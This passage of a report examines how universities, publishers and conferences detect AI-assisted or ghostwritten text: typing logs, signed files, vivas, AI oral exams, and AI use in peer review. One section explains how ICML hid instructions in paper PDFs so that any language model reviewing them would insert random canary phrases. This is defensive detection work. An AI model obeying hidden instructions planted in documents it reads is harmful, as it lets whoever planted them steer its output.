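| New writers, combined data | About 3.4% | Up to 2.3% | 92% | 99% |
| New topic | About 22% | Up to 16% | 58% | 93% |

Mehta and colleagues also trained the programs on some collections and tested them on others. One program missed between 56% and 95% of the copied or assisted text in its worst results. A university would use such a program on students, keyboards and assignments that differ from those in the training data, so the combined result is probably a poor guide to the program's accuracy at that university.

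Paraphrasing was also harder to detect. In one collection, 90 people, mostly students on a course about language models, reworded AI answers as they typed. On this collection, the programs that had done best on the combined data scored about 76% on F1, which combines the share of AI-assisted texts a program catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If half the texts are AI-assisted, a program that flags everything scores 67%. A different program scored 87% on the same collection, but on the combined data it wrongly flagged 44% of honest writing by new writers. A university would have to choose between these programs without knowing how its students cheat.

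Pasting is much easier to detect. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, combined 1,447 sessions in which people wrote with optional suggestions from GPT-3 with 400 simulated sessions in which nearly all the text was pasted and then lightly edited. Their program identified almost all the simulated sessions and mistook only one real session for wholesale pasting. This shows that such behaviour would be detectable in a log, but because they designed the simulated cheating themselves, it doesn't show that real cheats behave that way.

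The program was much worse at distinguishing people who had accepted few or no suggestions from those who had accepted more. Writers kept 93% of the characters that GPT-3 contributed, but these came in small pieces amid ordinary typing. This may not matter to a university that allows AI suggestions, but a company paying for entirely human text would need a tool that records where each piece came from.

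### False alarms and the people who review them

Davalos and Zhang list several innocent reasons a record might look like wholesale pasting, such as dictating, working offline or drafting in another program. Clarity may encourage students to draft elsewhere, because its editor freezes when the internet connection drops. Davalos and Zhang conclude that a flag can be a reason to talk with a student but cannot support a finding of misconduct.

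The usual safeguard is to have a person review each flag. The makers of the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home, tested this safeguard. Their software flags typing that suggests copying, and it wrongly flags about 1% of honest test takers. Proctors then watch the video and decide whether to uphold the flag. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) added fake flags to 170 sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found anything wrong. The proctors did not know about the experiment.

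Proctors rejected only half of the fake alerts. Their guidelines had told them to look for irregular typing, which was the stated reason for the alerts. Duolingo then removed that criterion and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour on the video. In a second experiment, with another 170 sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts. They also rejected 13% of real alerts, up from 9%.

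If nearly all the real alerts were correct, a proctor's agreement multiplied the odds of copying by about 1.8 (91% ÷ 50%) originally and by about 3 (87% ÷ 29%) under the new guidelines. Human review therefore added less than one might hope, and it protected some groups better than others. In the first experiment, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts against Western test takers, 40% against Indian test takers and 18% against Chinese test takers. Under the new guidelines, they rejected 87%, 58% and 71%, respectively. The groups were small, with only 28 Chinese test takers in the first experiment, but the original gap between Chinese and Western test takers is very unlikely to be due to chance.

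### Logins, locations and typing rhythm

If a ghostwriter logs in as the student and writes the essay on the platform, the writing record will show authentic composition. Curtis notes that writing platforms may hold other evidence of this kind of contract cheating, including login times, session lengths and IP addresses, which give a rough location. A login from Nairobi an hour after one from Leeds suggests that two people are using the account, although a VPN can also make a student's computer appear to be in another country. Location data are less useful if the ghostwriter shares the student's network, as a flatmate might.

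*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined the typing of 928 people in paid online studies in 2025 and concluded that about 9% had submitted answers consistent with AI or another form of outsourcing. These people were more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant, perhaps because one person was running several accounts. If they were about twice as likely, a shared location raises the chance of outsourcing only from 9% to about 17%. Location is therefore better used to support other evidence, such as the supplier's records that Chegg gave Monash University.

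*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) also describes research at ETS, an American testing organisation, in which keystroke patterns could help show whether the same person had typed two essays. A ghostwriter using the student's account would type with a different rhythm from the student's. If the student copied out a ghostwriter's essay, the rhythm would match, but the pauses might resemble those of someone copying. Checking both rhythm and pauses would make cheating harder, though a student who paraphrased the essay might still pass. Software can also imitate human typing, so a natural-looking record is weaker evidence than these studies imply.

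The same property creates a privacy problem. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 keystrokes were enough to pick out one person among 1,000, so a university that stores detailed typing logs is storing data that could identify the typists. Condrey's method rounds the timings to limit this risk. Davalos and Zhang show that much coarser logs, which take a snapshot every 45 seconds and store no text, would still reveal large pastes. But detecting the pauses that distinguish composing from copying requires more detailed, and therefore less private, logs.

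Students may also dislike being recorded. In Zhu and colleagues' small trial, 30 people who imagined using the records to check someone else's writing rated the idea 4.36 out of 5 on questions about fairness and trust. Another 30 who took the writer's role averaged 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, and some were uneasy about such detailed recording. The ratings don't measure whether the checkers would have judged authorship correctly. UCLA's *Turnitin Clarity* has course-outline wording that tells students in advance what the tool records, which addresses objections to secrecy but not to the recording itself.

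### A defence for honest writers

Supporters of writing records can accept most of these objections. Mills asks students to share process reports, and Grammarly advertises Authorship as a way for students to prove that they did their own work. On this view, a record is useful if it helps an honest student answer an accusation, even if it can't certify everybody. Three weeks of drafts would help a student wrongly flagged by a detector, as many have been, much more than a clean score from another detector.

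Having a full writing record is stronger evidence of honesty than lacking one is of cheating, particularly while keeping a record is voluntary. Suppose that a flag and other evidence leave an even chance that a student cheated, that 40% of honest students have a full record, and that 10% of cheats could produce one just as convincing. If the student has a record, the chance of cheating falls to 20%. If not, it rises only to 60%, because most honest students don't have one either.

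If the university makes everyone keep a record and 95% of honest students do so, a missing record raises the chance that a student cheated to about 95%. An honest student whose laptop broke, or who wrote the essay in a notebook, would be in serious trouble. Compulsory records would make cheating harder to hide, but they would also make a missing record more damaging to honest students. It is probably best to let students who have done nothing suspicious keep their records and share them only if someone questions their work.

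### Signed files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard that lets software attach a tamper-evident record, called a manifest, to a file. The software lists facts about the file, such as which program made it, and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even a comma in the content changes. It signs the list and the hash with a private key, which a certificate links to a named company or person. The reader's software then recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

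The standard suits photographs better than essays, because plain text has no separate compartment for a manifest. C2PA's implementation guidance gives text as an example of a format that cannot hold one, but the specification now offers a way round this. Constable and Hadley (2026) explain in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that it encodes each byte of the manifest as one of 256 invisible characters. A 5,000-byte manifest adds about 5,000 invisible characters to the essay. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, these characters survive copying and pasting, and version 2.4 of the specification also provides methods for web pages and structured text.

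Manifests do not survive retyping, and some programs may remove them, so a missing manifest is not evidence of who wrote the text. A valid one shows who signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. If a student types a chatbot's essay into an editor that signs every document, the signature will still be valid. A manifest stating that a human wrote the text adds only proof of who made that statement. The credential is about as reliable as the writing log if the platform that recorded the writing signed it, and about as reliable as the student's word if the student did.

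C2PA's most useful feature for authorship may be the trusted time-stamp, which it describes as "proof of existence". A novelist with a time-stamped manuscript from 2021 could show that ChatGPT did not write it. For new work a time-stamp proves much less, but it can show that a student's drafts existed before anyone made an accusation.

### Signed promises

Universities that worry about ghostwriting often ask students to sign a statement that the work is their own. If every student has to sign, cheaters sign too, so a signature doesn't help identify them. The requirement can still be useful if signing makes students more honest.

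The best-known evidence for such an effect has been discredited. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a form before filling it in rather than after. In 2020 the same researchers and two others published six failed attempts to reproduce this result: five variations, with 4,559 people in total, and a close repeat of one original experiment, with 1,235 people. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that the data from its experiment with a car insurer were fabricated.

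Those studies compared two places for the signature, so they do not show that signing is useless. In *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (2015), Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, testing an honour code and a stern warning about the consequences of cheating in online exams in India and a paid online task. The honour code reduced cheating only slightly, and that reduction could have been due to chance, while the warning cut cheating roughly in half. This fits Weaver and Prelec's finding that rewarding truthful answers worked better than a signed oath. A promise alone probably does little, and most of the benefit comes from making people believe that a false one will have consequences for them.

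### The Human Authored mark

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a human-authorship label for books in January 2025. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) reports that at first only members could use it, and only for single-author books. The label now covers books with several authors, and Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that non-members can pay to register and publishers can buy certifications in batches. The Guild directs writers whose books are published in the UK to the Society of Authors.

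The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows only a trivial amount of AI-generated text. Writers may use AI to correct spelling and grammar word by word, but not to rewrite whole sentences. When the scheme launched, the Guild also allowed them to use AI for brainstorming and research. It now accepts brainstorming only at a very general level, and considers using AI to develop characters or plot to be against the spirit of the scheme, even if the book contains no generated text. Readers who see the mark are unlikely to know these rules or that they have changed.

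The mark means only that a human wrote the text, which is true of a human ghostwriter's novel no matter whose name is on the cover. The Guild verifies the identity of the people who register, limits how many new titles they can register in a year and publishes a searchable database of registered books, but nobody checks the text before the Guild issues the mark. An author who lies breaks the licence agreement and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may have to pay substantial damages.

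The Guild rejects the criticism that this is merely an honour system, because authors make similar legally binding promises in every publishing contract. That is a fair answer about liability, but it gives less reason to believe the promise, because an author has little to fear from a penalty if nobody is likely to discover the lie.

Unlike a compulsory declaration, a voluntary mark can be informative, because honest authors may be more willing to apply for it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 new books contain a lot of AI text. If 20% of the other authors register their books but only 2% of the authors who used AI do, 96% of the marked books will be human-written. A mark that increased sales would also attract more of the authors who used AI. If 15% of them registered, the human-written share of marked books would fall to 76%, compared with 70% for all 1,000 books.

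The Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, and may buy detection software if that changes. It is right about AI-edited prose, but too pessimistic about plain chatbot output. The Guild could run detection software on a random sample of registered books each year and ask the writers of flagged books for their drafts. Even a small chance of getting caught might put off dishonest authors if the penalty were severe, as it did potential essay buyers in Rigby and colleagues' experiment.

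## Oral checks and supervised assessment

A university can question students in a viva or supervise them while they work, instead of relying on writing records or signed statements. Universities used both methods long before essay mills existed, and chatbots have given some lecturers a reason to return to them. *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* (Gecker, 2026) describes a biomedical engineering class at Cornell University where students have to defend their work aloud to an instructor.

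### After a suspicion, or for everyone

Some universities hold a viva only when they already suspect a student. Ansari reports that King's College London and University College London use investigatory vivas, and that 21 of the 55 policies sampled mention oral checks or checks on the writing process. An examiner might ask why the student preferred one theory to another, what a term in the third paragraph means, or how they found a particular source. According to TEQSA's *Detection*, a guide for universities, an interview may make a formal hearing unnecessary, but every student should have the same opportunity to answer the evidence.

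An examiner who knows that a writer is under suspicion may take hesitation as confirmation. Duolingo's proctors, for example, upheld half of the fake alerts they reviewed.

Other universities examine every student on a course, whether or not anyone suspects them. *Using LLMs to support assessment* describes Oxford's long-standing practice, in which examiners may ask about the submitted work and anything else on the syllabus. Examining everyone removes the stigma of being called in. If the viva counts towards the grade, a student who can't explain a bought essay loses marks without anyone needing to prove misconduct.

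### Knowing the work and having written it

A viva directly tests what a student knows, but it gives only indirect evidence of who wrote the essay. A student who buys an essay a week early can study it, look up the sources and rehearse likely questions. A chatbot makes this easier, because it can explain the essay it has just written and then ask practice questions. An honest student may do badly because they finished the essay a month ago or because they panic.

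Honest students can also have a poor understanding of their own work. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites research published before ChatGPT in which about a third of introductory programming students whose code passed automated tests struggled to explain it. Some of them may have had help, but beginners often get a program working by trial and error.

A failed viva is weaker evidence of ghostwriting when honest students often fail too. Suppose there is a 30% chance, based on other evidence, that a student bought an essay, and that 80% of buyers fail the viva. If 5% of honest students also fail, a failure raises that chance to 87%. If a third of honest students fail, it rises only to 51%, which barely meets the balance of probabilities.

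Nobody seems to have measured these rates in a trial like Deakin's, where examiners would question some students who wrote the work and some who did not. The case for using vivas to test authorship therefore rests mostly on experience and on the plausible idea that people know their own work better than other people's.

### Quizzes on the student's own words

In *How well do students know their writing?*, Quesnel and Stoesz (2025) tested Auth+, an automated substitute for a viva that generates a quiz of about three minutes from a student's assignment. In mid-2022, a Canadian lecturer required 51 third-year computing students to use it on three assignments, and 24 of them let the researchers analyse their results.

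The quiz had six questions. Some asked students to pick out their own sentences from their classmates', some to distinguish their original sentences from altered versions, and some to fill in missing words. Auth+ classed any score below 75% as a failure that needed investigation, so a student could pass with at most one mistake.

Of the 23 students whose quiz scores for the final paper appear in the results, nine failed. If all 23 wrote their own papers, the false positive rate was 39%. The average score was about 78%. If every student had that chance of answering each question correctly, about nine would have failed through bad luck alone, so a six-question quiz with this pass mark is too short to support an accusation.

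Students who remembered more details from a short passage about a bank robbery scored higher on the quiz. Scores had no clear relationship with grades or with 28 possible signs of contract cheating that the lecturer and graders looked for. Those signs are largely unvalidated, so their lack of a clear relationship with scores is weak evidence about the quiz. The link with memory is more worrying, because people tend to remember what they meant better than their exact wording. Students also complained that some questions used quotations and references, whose wording was not theirs.

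Quesnel and Stoesz have since run laboratory experiments in which they controlled whether people submitted their own writing, someone else's or AI text. In the preliminary results, people who studied text they had not written scored high enough to pass as its authors. This is the best evidence so far that preparation can defeat such a check, although recognising sentences is easier than defending an argument.

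The questions with missing words revive an older method. The Glatt Plagiarism Screening Program, from the 1980s, deleted every fifth word of an essay and had its supposed author fill in the gaps. Authors should do better than strangers, but anyone can guess many of the words from context. The method should work less well on chatbot text, which is more predictable, so a student who didn't write it can guess more of the missing words.

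### The cost of checking everyone, and of checking a sample

A 15-minute viva for each of 300 students takes 75 examiner hours, not counting preparation, breaks or a second examiner. Sarne and colleagues cite an introductory computing course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams. The conversations alone would have taken about 105 hours, but the total was about 180.

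A university could instead hold vivas on a random sample of assignments. If it samples 10% of them and a viva detects bought work 80% of the time, a student has an 8% chance of being caught on each bought assignment. Someone who buys all 20 assignments in a degree has an 81% chance (1 − 0.92²⁰) of being caught at least once. If honest students fail 5% of the vivas they take, each has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly implicated on any one assignment and a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) over the whole degree.

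| Assignments followed by a viva | Caught, if the student buys one | Caught, if the student buys two | Caught, if the student buys all 20 | Honest students wrongly implicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 15% | 81% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 20% | 36% | 99% | 22% |
| All | 80% | 96% | Almost 100% | 64% |

Sampling therefore works much better against habitual cheating than against a single purchase. Most of the Australian students who admitted obtaining assignments had done so only once or twice, so a 10% sample would have missed most of them. Sampling should work better against students who use a chatbot for everything. It may also deter some of the others, since an 8% risk per assignment is well above the 1% risk that deterred most potential buyers in Rigby and colleagues' experiment when the penalty was repeating the year.

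These figures assume that the university selects each assignment independently and that a student's result in one viva does not affect the chance of failing the next. The second assumption is doubtful. Suppose the 5% false alarm rate comes entirely from the 10% of students who freeze in half their vivas. With a 10% sample, only about 6% of all honest students are wrongly implicated, but 64% of those prone to freezing are. If one buyer in five prepares well enough to pass every time, the average chance of catching a student who buys everything falls from 81% to 70%.

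The last column is also a good reason not to treat a failed viva as proof of misconduct. If every assignment had a viva and every failure led to a misconduct finding, most honest students would have a finding against them by graduation. The same error rate would do much less harm if a poor viva only lowered the mark.

### Oral exams run by AI

Software can save much of the staff time. In spring 2026, Sarne and colleagues used it to examine 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Students could use AI to write their programs. They then typed answers to three questions about specific lines of their code, in a recorded room with no supervisor. A good answer led to a harder question. Students had 16 minutes, not counting the time the software took to prepare questions.

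One AI agent conducted the exam, another graded the transcript without direct access to the code, and a third graded the code without seeing the exam. The exam counted for 75% of the final grade and the code for 25%. The AI models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average, or less than $750 for all 546 exams.

On the third exercise, the exam score correlated with students' average degree grades (0.42) but had almost no correlation with the score for the quality of their code (−0.07). This is consistent with AI having made good code a poor guide to understanding, but the software may also have judged code quality poorly. The researchers have not yet compared the exam grades with those of human examiners.

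The software rates authorship separately from understanding, and the authorship rating never affects the grade, which is sensible. In one case, the code looked strongly machine-generated, with the same pattern repeated across four files, but the student explained it step by step. The software gave the student 92 for the exam and recorded authorship as "established". That authorship finding goes too far, because someone who had carefully studied generated code could have given the same explanation. Another student could not explain a loop and then said they had not written that line. The software gave this student 69 and referred the question of authorship to staff.

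*Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) describes a chatbot examiner instructed to decide whether the student is the "genuine author". The chatbot is a proof of concept, and no students took part in a trial.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) reports on spoken exams for two New York University classes of 36 and 37 students. A voice agent questioned each student about their project and a case study, and three language models graded the transcript. In the first class, the models initially gave identical scores in 29% of assessments and agreed in 74% after each received the others' reasoning. In the second class, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. Agreement among models does not show that the grades are right, and the only comparison with human graders was informal.

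The researchers put the full cost at about $0.11 per student-minute. At that rate, 15-minute exams for 300 students would cost about $500. A human examiner would need 75 hours, which would cost $1,875 at the $25 an hour the researchers assume. Writing a new exam took them another four to eight hours.

The first class also exposed failures that could have made a knowledgeable student look ignorant. In 31% of its questioning turns, the agent asked several questions at once. If a student paused for five seconds, it interrupted with "Are you there?" It was supposed to choose case studies at random, but it chose the same one in six of seven exams over six days, so students could have warned one another. Better software reduced the share of turns with multiple questions to 11% and fixed the random selection, but the interruptions continued even with a 15-second limit.

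Students chose when to take the New York exam and recorded themselves on a webcam. A recording may deter them from getting help, but it might not show a second screen where another chatbot suggests answers, so an oral exam needs supervision as much as a written one does.

### Tasks that are harder to outsource

Universities could also set coursework that students are less tempted to buy. In *Contract cheating and assessment design*, Bretag, Harper and colleagues (2019) used the Australian student and staff surveys to examine which assessments were most likely to make students consider contract cheating. They measured students' perceptions, not which assessments the respondents themselves would outsource.

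Times Higher Education's *Lecturers struggling to combat essay mills with assessment design* (2019) reports that students thought cheating least likely on vivas, in-class tasks, personalised assignments and reflections on work placements. Even for these, about one in ten students who had not cheated thought it likely, as did 15% to 20% of those who had. For common assignments involving research and analysis, the figures rose to about one in four students who had not cheated and one in three who had. Students thought cheating no less likely on "real world" tasks than on other common assignments, although lecturers often recommend such tasks to prevent it.

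Only a quarter to a third of lecturers set any of the four safer tasks at least moderately often. TEQSA (2022) recommends all four, but its advice predates ChatGPT, and personalised assignments and placement reflections now look weaker. A ghostwriter charges more for a personalised essay or has to ask about the student's placement, but a chatbot can write a plausible reflection from a few details. Vivas and in-class tasks should be more secure because they limit the help a student can use during the assessment.

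An oral presentation differs from a viva. Tracey Bretag points out in Times Higher Education's *Cheats ‘exploiting false sense of security’ in exams* (2020) that somebody else may have done the research, written the notes and made the slides. She also says that lecturers tend to excuse a wooden performance as poor presenting, when the student may not know the work. The examiner therefore has to ask questions whose answers the student could not have scripted.

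### Cheating in the exam room

*Rethinking Assessment by Examination in the Age of Contract Cheating* (Lancaster and Clarke, 2017) describes the standard argument for exams, that security keeps third parties out. The Australian data cast doubt on this. Seven of the ten most common kinds of contract cheating that students reported involved help in exams, most often multiple-choice and short-answer ones. The ten kinds that staff most often detected all involved assignments.

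Harper estimates in *Academic Integrity in Higher Education* that a university the size of the Australian National University would find about 420 cases of contract cheating and 630 of exam cheating a year if it detected all the cheating that students report. Harper also lists paid exam takers as one segment of the cheating market, and told Times Higher Education that students have smuggled fake teeth into practical dentistry exams.

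This does not mean that exams are less secure than essays, because much of the exam cheating consisted of glancing at a neighbour's answers or whispering one, which may change a few marks. To have someone else handwrite a whole essay in an exam hall, a student would normally need an impersonator who could get past an identity check. Some tests were also barely supervised. In survey comments that Harper analysed, students described doing online quizzes together, and one said this was true of "literally everyone I know".

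An exam's security therefore depends on how the university runs it. An in-person essay exam with identity checks and no devices provides strong evidence that the student wrote the answers, while a multiple-choice quiz taken at home provides almost none.

### From policing coursework to securing the degree

A university that cannot secure every assignment can secure a few and base the degree on those. Ansari describes this as the current form of programmatic assessment, in which universities judge achievement across a whole course of study. TEQSA's 2025 guidance on assessment reform lets universities secure assessment at points across a degree, secure some of it in every unit, or combine the two.

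The University of Sydney divides its assessments into secure and open ones. Staff supervise the secure assessments, which include interactive oral exams. Students complete the open ones unsupervised and may use AI, so the university doesn't need a ban that would be hard to enforce.

England's regulator, the Office for Students, moved in the same direction in November 2026. *Making AI work for students* (2026), its report with the sector body Advance HE, draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. It found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge being tested. It also concluded that universities usually cannot tell for certain whether a student followed their AI policy. It recommends secure assessment as the most effective approach in many cases, but does not rule out well-designed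 tasks that include AI.

Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), officials of the two organisations, give the University of Bath as an example in their blog post *Making AI work for students*. Bath requires each assessment either to take place in a closed, AI-free environment or to be designed on the assumption that students will use AI.

The English research consisted of discussions, so it did not measure how well any of these systems prevents cheating. Its conclusion about unsupervised work is still consistent with research on ghostwriting, in which markers missed much of the bought work even when they were looking for it. Secure assessment is one of the few approaches that do not depend on identifying the writer afterwards.

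The rules for combining marks matter as much as the supervision. If coursework and a supervised exam count equally and the pass mark is 40%, a student who scores 70% on AI-generated coursework and 15% in the exam passes with 42.5%. To certify the student's own knowledge, the university would have to require a pass in the exam.

### Validity, disability, anxiety and money

In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a university provost objects that in-person exams are a poor test of students' skills. This objection is serious even if nobody can cheat in them, because a student cannot spend three weeks in an archive or debug a large program in a two-hour exam, and employers will expect graduates to use AI.

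Assessment can be secure without a traditional exam. For example, a student can write a dissertation over several months and then defend it in a viva. Rust (2026) argues in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework. They could keep essays for practice and feedback while giving more weight to supervised work in the final grade, though some students would then put less effort into the essays.

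Vivas may also disadvantage students with speech, hearing or processing difficulties and those working in a second language. One international student in New York said the difficulty was sometimes "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than knowing the material. At Bar-Ilan, students typed their answers and could choose Hebrew or English, and those entitled to extra time received it automatically. Typing removes some barriers but makes it easier to copy from a chatbot, so the recorded room was important. Fleming and Harrison-Graves say that assessment should be accessible and inclusive as well as valid, which in practice means offering alternatives before a student fails and has to appeal.

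Anxiety affects far more students. In New York, 83% of survey respondents in the first class and 63% in the second found the AI exam more stressful than a written one, although 70% and 66% thought it tested their real understanding. About 62% of students in the Auth+ pilot said working with the software made them nervous. All nine New York respondents who had taken an oral exam before still found the AI one more stressful, though practice might help. But some students with anxiety-related accommodations volunteered that they found the AI exam less stressful than typical exams.

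Universities can limit the harm by letting students try the format first and offering a second attempt. The Bar-Ilan software ends an exam without a grade if a student says they are panicking or cannot continue, and staff arrange another. A student could exploit this to get more time to prepare, but new questions would limit the benefit.

Money may be the hardest problem. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, says most English universities are trying to adapt without a roadmap or much money, and need help with how to change more than with what to aim for. Bretag and colleagues found that lecturers were more likely to set the four safer tasks if they felt their institution supported teaching. A university that cannot afford vivas for every student could start with dissertations and other final-year work, where a false pass undermines the degree most.

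## Peer review, paid human data and court filings

Judges, conference organisers and companies that buy ratings usually have to trust what people tell them about how a text was produced, whereas a university can question a student or move an assessment into an exam room. Research on ghostwritten coursework suggests that these institutions will catch few of the people who secretly use AI, especially where those people are overworked or paid by the piece and nobody questions them later. How much this matters depends on what the institution wanted from the person.

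### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

In machine learning, most leading research appears at conferences. Several researchers, usually unpaid, review each submission. An area chair, who is a more senior researcher, then weighs their scores and comments and recommends a decision. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received about 76,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting. It let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for their reviews.

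Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the reviews through a Pangram tool that sorts texts into five levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated. It classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells the tool, but Emi also ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated, so it is unlikely to have falsely flagged purely human reviews on a large scale. The 2022 reviews can't show how the tool classes a review that a chatbot wrote from the reviewer's rough notes, because hardly anyone was working that way then.

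In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared Pangram's labels with authors' complaints. They found 58 cases in which authors had accused a reviewer of submitting AI text. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and two fully human. Emi had put the labels online, so some authors may have checked them before complaining, which would make the agreement weaker evidence that the labels are accurate.

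Those 50 complaints covered only about one in 320 of the reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated. Many authors probably didn't notice, but Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) points out that authors also have little reason to report a favourable AI review. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concludes that reviewers were leaving the judgement to AI as well as the writing, since using AI only to polish a reviewer's opinion should not change the score. That is probably true of many of them, though reviewers too busy to write their own reviews may also be more lenient.

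ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both had classed as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated this as one possible sign of low quality, and ICLR punished no one for a flag alone. A false flag therefore did little harm, because at worst an area chair gave an honest review less weight. If the detectors missed an AI-generated review, it could help decide whether a doctoral student's paper was published, and the reviewer who submitted it would have saved several hours of unpaid work.

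### ICML's ban and how it was enforced

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adopted stricter rules in 2026. One of its two policies banned reviewers from using AI at all. The other let them use it to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on the ban for their papers, and did so for 29% of them. Reviewers under the ban had explicitly agreed not to use AI, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

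ICML enforced this with hidden text in each PDF rather than an ordinary AI-text detector. In text invisible to a human reader, it instructed any language model to include two specific phrases in its review, which ICML had picked at random from a list of 170,000. People then checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was just mentioning it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban.

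The check found 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had to review in order to submit. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every paper on which an offending reviewer is an author, whatever its merit. Innocent co-authors could therefore lose a publication because of a false flag. The ban covered about 53,000 reviews, so even a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have wrongly flagged about 50. ICML's much lower error rate made its penalty easier to defend. Even so, a match proved only that the reviewer had put the paper into an AI system and used some of its output. Agarwal and colleagues say they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

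Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, later surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously and ran Pangram on a sample of reviews:

| Measure | Under the ban | Some AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who admitted using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who admitted a use that their policy prohibited | 22.5% | 36.5% |
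| Sampled reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed | 52% | 65% |

The 22.5% is probably too low, because most reviewers did not answer and Kim and colleagues excluded reviewers ICML had caught. The 52% may overstate cheating, because the ban exempted grammar checkers, some of which now rewrite text with AI. As with bought essays, there were still far fewer recorded cases than admitted ones, and probably fewer admitted cases than real ones.

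ICML caught about 4.6% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers who were barred from using AI. If 22.5% of the others had also used it, ICML caught a little under one in five of the people who broke the rule. If 22.5% of reviews involved AI, a review without the phrases had a 79% chance of being free of it, only slightly higher than the 77.5% chance for an unchecked review.

The ban had some effect. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who had been willing to accept either. Pangram classed 48% of the sampled reviews as human-written when the reviewers were under the ban and 35% when they were not. Research on honour codes would suggest a weaker result, but reviewers under the ban also knew that ICML might reject their papers if they broke it, and that threat may have influenced them more than their promise to comply. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed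 their workload or said they had been unsure what was allowed.

The ban made almost no difference to a paper's chance of acceptance. In a second randomised comparison, ICML accepted 27.0% of papers whose reviewers were all under the ban and 26.5% of papers that could have reviewers under either policy. This is weak evidence that AI use in reviewing is harmless, because many reviewers of the second group were also under the ban, and the ban changed how only a minority of reviewers behaved. Neither policy allowed reviewers to delegate their judgement, so the experiment did not compare human judgement with AI judgement.

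### Answering for a review and forming the judgement

Both ICML policies made reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews. Of the reviewers who used AI, 83% said they stood behind all their substantive claims. One respondent argued that a reviewer who can "personally defend every claim" still owns the review. Another admitted that the AI might sometimes have changed their final judgement.

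Suppose a reviewer asks a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses, checks the five it lists, finds them all correct and submits them. The reviewer can honestly vouch for every sentence but may never have looked for any others. If a second reviewer asks a similar chatbot, the area chair may receive the same five points twice and take the agreement as confirmation.

Baumann and colleagues had two AI systems review 60 papers that people had also reviewed. The two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers. If n reviewers' scores have an average correlation of r, their average is about as informative as that of this many independent reviewers:

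Independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three human reviews therefore count as about 2.3 independent opinions, but three AI reviews count as only 1.5. This assumes that reviewers agree because they share the same errors. Agreement would be a good sign if the reviewers agreed because they were right.

ICLR's decisions offer a rough test of that. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time, and the higher average score from AI-written reviews 71% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because most papers had more human reviews to average, or because area chairs knew which reviews the detectors had flagged. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. Human and AI scores together predicted decisions better than human scores alone, so the scores from AI-written reviews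 did contain some information.

Area chairs can question a reviewer afterwards, and authors can reply to a review, but they normally do so in writing. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 15% of reviewers under the more permissive policy had used AI to understand, assess or answer authors' replies. A short call would be a better test, although a reviewer could prepare for it by studying text they had not written, as a student could for a viva.

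Conferences have begun to ask authors for such evidence. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, ran Pangram on submissions to its 2026 track for position papers. It then announced that it would reject 178 of them, and it asked authors to show substantial human engagement with another 123.

### People paid to answer surveys

Researchers and companies pay people online to answer surveys, write short texts and label data. Workers usually earn a fixed sum per task, so they can earn more per hour by having a chatbot do the work.

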